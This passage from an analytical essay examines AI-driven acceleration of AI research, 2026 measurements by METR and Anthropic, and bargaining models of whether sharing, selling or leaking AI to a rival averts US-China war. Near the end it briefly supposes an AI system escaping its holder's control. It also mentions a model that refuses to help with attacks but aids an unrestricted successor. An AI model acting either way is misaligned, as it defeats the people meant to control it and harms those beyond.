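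These estimates concern where the feedback could lead as automation advances. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether it is already strong enough. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported becoming about four times as productive while its models gained 16 points, or about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a ninefold gain over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

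### What companies and outside evaluators measured in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the newest outside measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

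The estimate also depends on which models METR compares. Anthropic's own scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

Other figures track how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's models did 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to Chan and colleagues. In an internal test of research judgment, Claude chose a better next step than a human researcher 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent the previous November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Even when AI's share of tasks rises quickly, the hardest tasks can still limit how fast research moves.

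People disagree widely about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work about 40 times as fast. METR's later finding fits the lower figure better, though the models had improved by then.

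None of this shows that β is above 1. AI could double the speed of research just once, which would double the right side of the growth rule without changing the exponent. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was doing little AI research at the time. Progress that kept accelerating while staff and computing power stayed constant would be stronger evidence, but no leading developer has held either constant.

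### Bottlenecks in computing power, time and ideas

Researchers need computing power to test new methods. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether extra research labor can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This bottleneck matters much less if developers can learn enough from small experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, conceding chips could be more dangerous for a government than conceding a better model, because the chips could add more to a rival's growth.

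Training runs can take three months or more. A follower that is four months behind may therefore be only about one round of improvement behind, and the leader cannot complete many rounds before the follower reaches the leader's current level. Developers can shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

AI may also quickly use up the improvements it finds easiest. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to speed up a training task that people had already made 33 times faster. The models made only small further gains, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary spurt of progress. For example, if a program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, no AI can more than double that speed.

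The overall ceiling may be much higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that software could become 100,000 times more efficient before reaching absolute limits, though progress might fade earlier. Once a leader nears any ceiling, a laggard on the same path closes the gap. The leader's large advantage would then last only about as long as the lag, unless the leader used that time to stop the laggard.

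The feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026. The odds that it will become strong enough as AI takes over more of the research look close to even, and this assessment could change within a year or two.

### How quickly followers have caught up

The *International AI Safety Report* puts open-weight models one year behind closed ones, a figure that mostly reflects the models of 2025. An Epoch AI estimate from May 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite, puts the lag at four months. The two estimates may use different measures, so the difference doesn't show that open-weight models caught up by eight months. Both are only a rough guide to the gap between two countries, because they compare open-weight models with closed ones.

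A four-month lead may already give a developer a large advantage in research. Anthropic's 16-point gain began with a model from February 2025 and took at most about a year and a half, or roughly a point a month. If each point makes researchers 9 percent more productive, a four-month lead makes them about 40 percent more productive. At the 15 percent threshold, it would make them about 75 percent more productive.

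Estimates based on released models may also understate the lead. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders knowing. A leader that stopped releasing its best models could pull ahead without widening the gap measured from released models. It would also deprive followers of answers to use for distillation.

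### From capability to military power

A state could become many times better at AI research without becoming many times stronger in war. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as coding and optimizing algorithms, from broad ones that affect the wider economy. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, because a computer can check the results quickly. The same is probably true of hacking, but not of building a missile defense, which needs factories, materials and physical tests.

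The most ambitious claims are about decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list routes to it that others have proposed, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and highly effective influence operations. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of such an advantage above half if one country alone builds superintelligence. It adds that the country might get there by outgrowing the rest of the world. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

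Nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle for these claims. Patell and Guest explain that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept. If a rival had 300 warheads and the leader could destroy or intercept 99 percent of them, three would still be expected to arrive. To have a 90 percent chance that none arrived, the leader would have to stop each one with a probability of more than 99.96 percent, assuming independent failures. It would also have to trust a system that it had never tested in a real war. A commenter on the post put the chance of decisive advantage below 10 percent for reasons like these, adding that effective countermeasures against drone swarms may exist.

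The threat of retaliation prevents total domination better than it prevents smaller gains. A state that leads in AI but could not survive a nuclear war might still win a conventional one, or disable a rival's power grid during a crisis.

Slow deployment gives the laggard some protection. If a new weapon takes two years to design and build, and the laggard starts four months later and works at the same speed, the leader has the weapon to itself for only four months. The laggard has less protection against cyberattacks, which a leader could launch almost at once, perhaps against the laggard's own AI program. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, but they may need time to install the fixes.

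Rivals may act before anyone knows which side of this debate is right. Patell and Guest argue that even if decisive advantage is impossible, governments that fear it may take extreme preventive action. Another reader of the post expects governments to make the opposite mistake and neglect the military uses of superintelligence because it looks like an ordinary commercial product.

### When a small concession matters

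We can combine the growth rule with the simple assumption that the leader wins a war with probability R^m/(1 + R^m), where R is the leader's capability divided by the laggard's. The exponent m measures how readily capability turns into military power. If m is 1, a leader 4.3 times as capable as the laggard has a 0.81 chance of winning. If m is 0.1, perhaps because both sides have secure nuclear forces, that chance is only 0.54.

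The table applies this to the earlier gift, which raises the laggard's starting level from 0.90 to 0.95. Each entry gives the leader's odds at time 1.9 without the gift, then with it.

| Feedback and growth | Weak conversion (m = 0.1) | Strong conversion (m = 1) | Effect of the gift with strong conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, equal speeds | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.51, 0.51 | Harmless |
| β = 1.5, equal speeds | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.70 | Stabilizing |
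| β = 1.5, laggard 5 percent faster | 0.51, 0.47 | 0.56, 0.24 | Decisive against the leader |
| β = 1.5, laggard 20 percent slower | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.97, 0.97 | Too small to help |

With strong conversion, the leader's odds at the start are 0.53. The earlier threshold of 0.25 applies if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits and both states are patient. At equal speeds and with β at 1.5, the leader's odds would rise by about 0.29 without the gift, which is above the threshold, so the laggard attacks. The gift reduces the rise to 0.17, and the laggard can wait if it expects to get most of the surplus from later peace.

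If the laggard grows 5 percent faster, the same gift is a serious mistake. Without it, neither side would have had a reason to fight, since the leader's odds would have risen only to 0.56. The gift makes them fall to 0.24 instead, and a leader that foresaw this would rather go to war than give it. A laggard that grows 20 percent more slowly, perhaps because it lacks chips, gains almost nothing from the gift and still has reason to attack.

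With weak conversion, no entry comes near the threshold. The gift is also harmless when feedback is weak, unless the capability includes something like a weapon that works only once complete. In that case, a state would care more about who finishes first than about the ratio of capabilities, and a lead of a few weeks could matter if the winner could use the weapon immediately.

In this illustration, a small, general gift can therefore be decisive only if feedback and conversion are both strong. Even then, whom the gift helps depends on differences in growth of a few percent, but METR, with weeks of access to a single company, could only narrow its estimate of the speed-up to a factor between 1.3 and 3. A government would know even less about a rival's secret program.

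## Whether offering or tolerating AI diffusion to a rival can avert conflict

Governments must decide how to handle a rival's access to AI before anyone knows how fast a lead will grow. Writers on the rivalry between the United States and China have proposed sharing the technology, balancing it with threats, promising restraint, denying it to the rival, and conceding nothing because an attack is unlikely. They disagree mostly about how likely an attack is and whether the leader's promises could still hold after it succeeds.

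### Building the best AI together

Goldstein and Salib want both countries to reach powerful AI at the same time, so that neither has a reason to attack first. Disarmament seems unworkable to them because a country that gives up frontier AI also loses the medicine and growth it would have brought, whereas giving up missiles frees money for things like schools. Sharing requires a much smaller sacrifice, because copying a model takes nothing from its original owner.

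They think a promise to share would fail on its own, since either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. They therefore propose a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every other developer. It would merge leading American and Chinese labs, receive both governments' AI investment, and tune a separate version of each model for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival would gain little from having the same model.

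Letting AI diffuse to a rival appeals least to a leader when it is far ahead, which is also when the rival has the most to fear. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) compare the competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, but a runner who starts half a mile from the finish may reasonably choose to run.

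They also consider races with momentum, where each further step ahead is worth more than the last. For example, a 5 percent better AI might raise a country's chance of winning a conflict by 5 percent, and a 10 percent better one by 20 percent. They argue that extra effort brings the smallest gain near a tie, and that the opponent can match it. But if feedback makes a small early lead grow by itself, extra effort near a tie could decide the race, and both sides would have more reason to race.

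Either country could also leave and take the laboratory's weights and methods. Both would then start with the same knowledge, but the one with more chips would pull ahead. The plan therefore depends on an equal split of computing power, which is probably the part Washington would find hardest to accept.

### Keeping a balance through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a balance based on threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They expect a state to sabotage any rival AI project that seems close to dominance, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centers. Each side knows this, so neither should try for dominance.

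Sabotage could slow a leader's rise with much less damage than war, and the leader would not have to hand anything over. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) describes a model by Schram in which a declining state uses low-level conflict this way, so it no longer needs a full war.

However, the trailing country has to find the right project in time, which may be hard if a company keeps its best model to itself. The leader may also respond to sabotage with force. Goldstein and Salib note that people strongly dispute whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war. If it could not, the threat of sabotage would either lack credibility or could lead to the war it was meant to prevent.

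Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, so their argument for a balance between rivals gives little support to tolerating leaks.

### Promising restraint while keeping the capability

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could keep its lead and still convince rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They argue that restraint is in America's own interest because a preventive war would be very damaging even if the United States won. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

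One obstacle is that the United States must keep its promise after its power has grown. In one model, the US government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The rival can start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If it waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage, and an aggressive government would gain V by exploiting it. A government that breaks a public pledge loses m, so an aggressive one will keep its word only if m is at least V.

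Suppose c is 10, V is 100 and m is 40. An aggressive government would make the pledge because it would lose 10 in a war, and would then break the pledge to gain 60. Ordinary penalties for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, may be far too small to prevent this. A country with a decisive advantage would also care less about its reputation.

Spending money in advance is even less convincing. Both kinds of government would pay to prevent a war, and the aggressive one would be willing to pay more because it expects to gain more later. The rival therefore can't tell from the payment which kind it faces.

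The other obstacle is that intentions can change after the promise. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is possible. Suppose a rival is 90 percent sure that the present government is restrained, but sees a 10 percent chance each year that an aggressive one will permanently replace it. After five years, its confidence that the government in power is restrained has fallen to 53 percent, even if it was right about the original one.

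Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. It could also renew its promise through regular diplomacy as governments change. Congress could tighten its control over the use of force, but would need to define force carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, which might not cover an AI-enabled first strike that lasted hours and involved no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

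Their stronger remedies would make a breach physically difficult or very expensive:

- The United States could keep many of its chips in a third country and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. An aggressive government might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.
- It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to judge who had attacked whom, and either side might deceive it. A weapon that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace has an easier task, because it only needs to know where it is.
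- It could arrange for important military data centers to lose power automatically if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

They also consider training AI systems to refuse to help with trampling. Since this training is easy to undo, a rival would need proof that nobody had altered the model after it was inspected. The rival would also need proof that no secret model existed. Even a system that refused to help with trampling directly might help build a successor without the same limits, or invent something useful for an attack.

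Restraint measures can avert a preventive war without fully reassuring the rival. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if the United States gained a decisive advantage and abused it, and 30 if the rival started a preventive war. The rival sees an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that Washington would abuse it. Its expected loss from waiting is about 51, more than the loss from war, so it attacks. If restraint measures lower only the last probability to 40 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 26 and the rival waits.

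Patell and Guest accept that restraint would probably fail with a rival that was sure of all three. Their definition also leaves a gap, because a country that promises not to destroy its rival may still use its greater strength to win every smaller dispute. In the bargaining models, even a laggard that is certain to survive can have reason to attack, because it expects a much smaller share of the benefits.

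### Denying the rival and staying ahead

American officials have mostly defended denying rivals the technology. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Denial can preserve both the lead and peace only if the controls work and the rival accepts falling behind.

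MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, doubts that the controls achieve much. He argues that Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because Washington could cut them off. He says they prefer a temporary gap in capability to permanent dependence, so controls only help them push local companies toward self-sufficiency. But even if China would build its own chips anyway, controls could still delay it, and where feedback is strong, a gap of a few years might decide the outcome.

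Liu and Wen's model offers a different argument for barriers. A rising state and a declining state are dividing benefits that a trade barrier shrinks. The rising state decides whether to remove the barrier, and the declining state can accept an offer or start a war, either trade or military. The winner takes all later benefits, but the war makes the barrier permanent.

Suppose the benefits are worth 1 per period without the barrier and 0.9 with it, δ is 0.9, and war costs the declining state a one-off 1. That state's chance of winning is 0.60 now and 0.52 from the next period on. If the rising state removes the barrier at once, war is worth 0.60 × 10 − 1 = 5.0 to the declining state. The declining state fights because peace can give it at most 1 + 0.9 × (5.2 − 1) = 4.78, which is all of this period's benefits plus the discounted value of its weaker threat of war from the next period on.

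If the barrier stays for one more period, the winner of a war gets a stream worth only 9, so fighting is worth 0.60 × 9 − 1 = 4.4 to the declining state. Peace is worth up to 0.9 + 3.78 = 4.68, because the rising state will remove the barrier once the shift is over. The declining state now prefers to wait, even though its odds of winning fall just as much as before.

Liu and Wen use this to explain why the United States and China avoided a trade war until 2018. Large trade barriers remained until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and removing them raised the value of winning. The history is consistent with this explanation, but many other things changed between 2001 and 2018, including China's leadership and foreign policy.

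Chip controls differ from the barrier in this model because they change the odds. Whether they raise or lower the risk of war depends on which country is more likely to attack. If China fears falling behind, refusing it chips speeds up the shift it fears and gives it more reason to attack. If the United States fears decline, the controls slow China's rise and reduce the American motive for war, as low-level conflict does in Schram's model.

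A closer parallel to the barrier would be a standing US offer to open trade in AI after the dangerous period, provided China had not started a fight. In the model, the rising state removes the barrier because it loses nothing by doing so. Washington, however, might find that selling the chips would still weaken the United States, and refuse.

### How likely a preventive attack is

All these proposals would matter less if a preventive attack were very unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which states race toward AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place them at the low end of opinion on this risk and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

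A low probability of attack limits how much any concession can be worth to the leader. If the chance of an attack is 2 percent and the leader would lose a third of the benefits in every period from a war, eliminating that risk is worth less than 1 percent of the benefits per period. The leader would usually give up far more by making a transfer large enough to change the military odds.

This argument is weaker if the war could turn nuclear, because the damage might be many times larger than the benefits in dispute. The probability could also change. Patell and Guest think officials may worry more about decisive advantage as AI improves.

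Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to prevent one, which complicates the case for diffusion. A leader that chooses to share its technology has presumably decided that it can accept losing its monopoly. But if the technology leaks, the leader may expect to lose its monopoly and consider attacking while it is still ahead. The leak could then make war more likely, even as it made the laggard feel safer.

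### When capability leaks instead

A government might be tempted to let a rival catch up through theft or copying. This would narrow the gap, as an open offer to share the technology would, but nobody would have to defend an unpopular offer, and developers would avoid security measures that slow their research.

Goldstein and Salib write that leaks are "a feature" when rivals need to progress together. The leaks they mean are conversations among researchers in a joint laboratory that both governments have approved. Their argument depends on that agreement, so it does not apply to a government that leaves its companies' secrets poorly guarded.

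A leader in AI can tailor what it offers a rival to the danger it wants to reduce, and can ask for inspections or military restraint in return. If the technology leaks instead, the rival may get all of it at once and owes nothing for it. A thief can also pass a copy to other states or criminals, or lose it to them.

A leak may not reassure the government that gains the technology. A company that copies a foreign model may not tell the army how good the copy is, and a government that holds stolen weights can't be sure that its rival has nothing better. The leading state may also fail to notice the leak and so underestimate its rival when they bargain, which is one of the oldest explanations for war.

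Leaks through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can be hard to establish. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched the American company OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI claimed that r1 was a distillation of GPT-4o but did not publish its evidence. If the claim was true, r1 was weaker evidence that Chinese developers could reach the frontier by themselves. An outside government had to estimate Chinese strength without knowing whether the claim was true.

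Protecting intellectual property later became a diplomatic issue. Asia Times (2026) expected it and the risks of frontier models to top the agenda when Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026.

### Chips and talks in 2025 and 2026

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration halted exports of AI chips in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that it could again sell the H20, a processor designed to meet American export limits. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

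Some of the new license conditions resemble the paced transfers in the bargaining models. Under the Federal Register text, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users. However, the cap applies to each product separately, and American customers can also buy better chips. The conditions bind exporters and buyers but require no commitment from the Chinese government.

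Few licensed chips seem to have reached China. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in September that they were still not going there. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. He thought China was probably many years behind in building its own. If MacCarthy is right about Beijing's fear of dependence, China is turning the chips down because Washington can stop the sales, which is also why selling them looks safe to Washington.

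Chinese companies were getting computing power that Washington had not agreed to sell them. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that license rules covered firms with headquarters or a parent company in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, but those firms could still rent chips owned by others. The Commerce Department had said in early 2025 that it would not enforce a broader Biden administration rule, and it did not replace that rule until November 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

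The government knew about this leak and did not stop it, though disagreement within the administration may explain the delay in acting better than any wish to reassure China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centers by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times.

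On 16 November 2026, the administration moved to close these routes. It gave overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms 90 days to obtain American licenses. Shipments of covered chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a license, unless an American company runs the data center. Wang (2026) notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, so the effect will depend on enforcement.

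China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, although Washington had apparently received nothing specific in return for the access it was closing off. Tolerating a leak of technology can thus lead a rival to expect continued access, even if the two sides never bargained over it, and to threaten retaliation when the access ends.

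Beijing has held back so far. Trump's successful lobbying for Huang's return to Nvidia encouraged Chinese officials who hope for more sales. China also has ways to retaliate well short of force. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. Its pause on mineral export curbs now runs until 10 January, when tariff relief and a pause on rare-earth controls also expire.

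The two governments have made more progress on talks. At a summit in May 2026, the presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration. Xi's visit in September produced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the name both sides agreed to use. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House did not define an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

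Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the new dialogue would meet by November, and MacCarthy expected a session just before the presidents met in Shenzhen that month. In Shenzhen, the presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how this would work.

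In early December 2026, the H200 was still the most powerful chip that could be sold under license, the new rule on overseas computing was taking effect, and the trade truce was holding. None of the announced agreements exchanges AI capability for Chinese military restraint. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### One rivalry and three kinds of transfer

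The following invented example combines the tests from earlier sections. The leader's chance of winning a war is 0.50 now and will rise to 0.80 if no AI technology passes to the rival. War would destroy a fifth of the benefits, both sides are very patient, and they expect to split the surplus from later peace equally. War today is therefore worth 0.40 per period to each side and, as before, both will keep the peace only if the leader's later chance of winning is between 0.375 and 0.625.

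All the numbers in the table are invented. The last row gives the leader's expected loss per period from misuse of the transferred capability or loss of control over it.

| Test | Hosted access | Chip sales | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the leader's later odds | 0.03 | 0.05 per shipment | 0.25, but possibly 0.10 or 0.45 |
| Leader's later odds | 0.77 | 0.60 after four shipments | 0.55, but possibly 0.70 or 0.35 |
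| Who sets the pace | The leader, day by day | The leader, shipment by shipment | The thief |
| What the leader can withdraw | Access, but not a distilled copy | Only later shipments | Nothing, though the weights become outdated |
| What it can ask for in return | Limits on use | Limits on use and inspection of data centers | Nothing |
| Expected loss from misuse or loss of control | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

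Hosted access is the safest transfer and does the least to prevent war. With the leader's odds at 0.77, the laggard can expect 0.28 per period from later bargaining, less than the 0.40 it could get by attacking now. The laggard might still make a smaller promise in exchange for access, such as reporting AI accidents promptly.

Four shipments of chips would lower the leader's odds to 0.60 and leave the laggard with 0.42, enough to make waiting worthwhile. Three would leave it with only 0.38, which is too little, so the laggard will wait only if it believes all four will arrive. The leader has a strong reason to deliver them while the laggard can still attack at even odds, but that reason weakens once the leader's new technology is in service. The shipments would have to arrive before then, so the leader would lose much of the leverage it hoped to keep by selling in installments.

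Theft works about as well as the chip sale if its effect on the odds matches the central estimate. But nobody chooses the size of that effect, and the laggard still has reason to attack if the stolen weights shift the odds by only 0.10, while the leader has reason to attack if they shift the odds by 0.45. The effect also fades as newer models appear, so the laggard would have to keep stealing to stay reassured.

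The leader may also fail to notice the theft. It would then keep offering 0.26, which would be a fair share if the leader's odds of winning were 0.80. At the leader's true odds of 0.55, the laggard could get 0.36 by fighting. The laggard would have to reveal the theft to prove its strength, and the leader might then use its newer models to restore the gap.

The effects of these transfers can also add up. If the leader sells four shipments and then loses its weights, its odds fall to 0.35. A leader that expects leaks should therefore offer less than it would if the offer were its only transfer.

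The risk of misuse is lowest for hosted access, which the leader can monitor, and highest for stolen weights. If an AI system escaped the thief's control, the harm would spread beyond the thief's borders. Goldstein and Salib worry that racing states will spend too little on preventing such a loss of control. A transfer might lower this risk if it ended the race, but would raise it if it only helped the laggard race faster.

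Even the chip sale lowers the leader's payoff. The leader gets 0.74 per period if nothing changes hands and the laggard does not attack, but 0.58 after four shipments, or 0.57 after the expected loss from misuse. A real government might accept decline where the model's laggard would fight, so the leader has to estimate the chance of an attack. Even if the sale would remove the danger completely, it is worth making only if that chance is above 50 percent. For the stolen weights, the threshold is 71 percent. If war now lowered the leader's payoff by a further 0.30 per period, and later bargaining stayed the same, the threshold for chips would fall to about 27 percent.

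Restraint can be worthwhile at much lower risk. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 percent, and measures like those of Patell and Guest would lower it to 6 percent but reduce the leader's payoff by 0.005 per period. An attack would leave the leader with 0.40 instead of 0.74, so lowering the risk is worth about 0.014, nearly three times the payoff given up.
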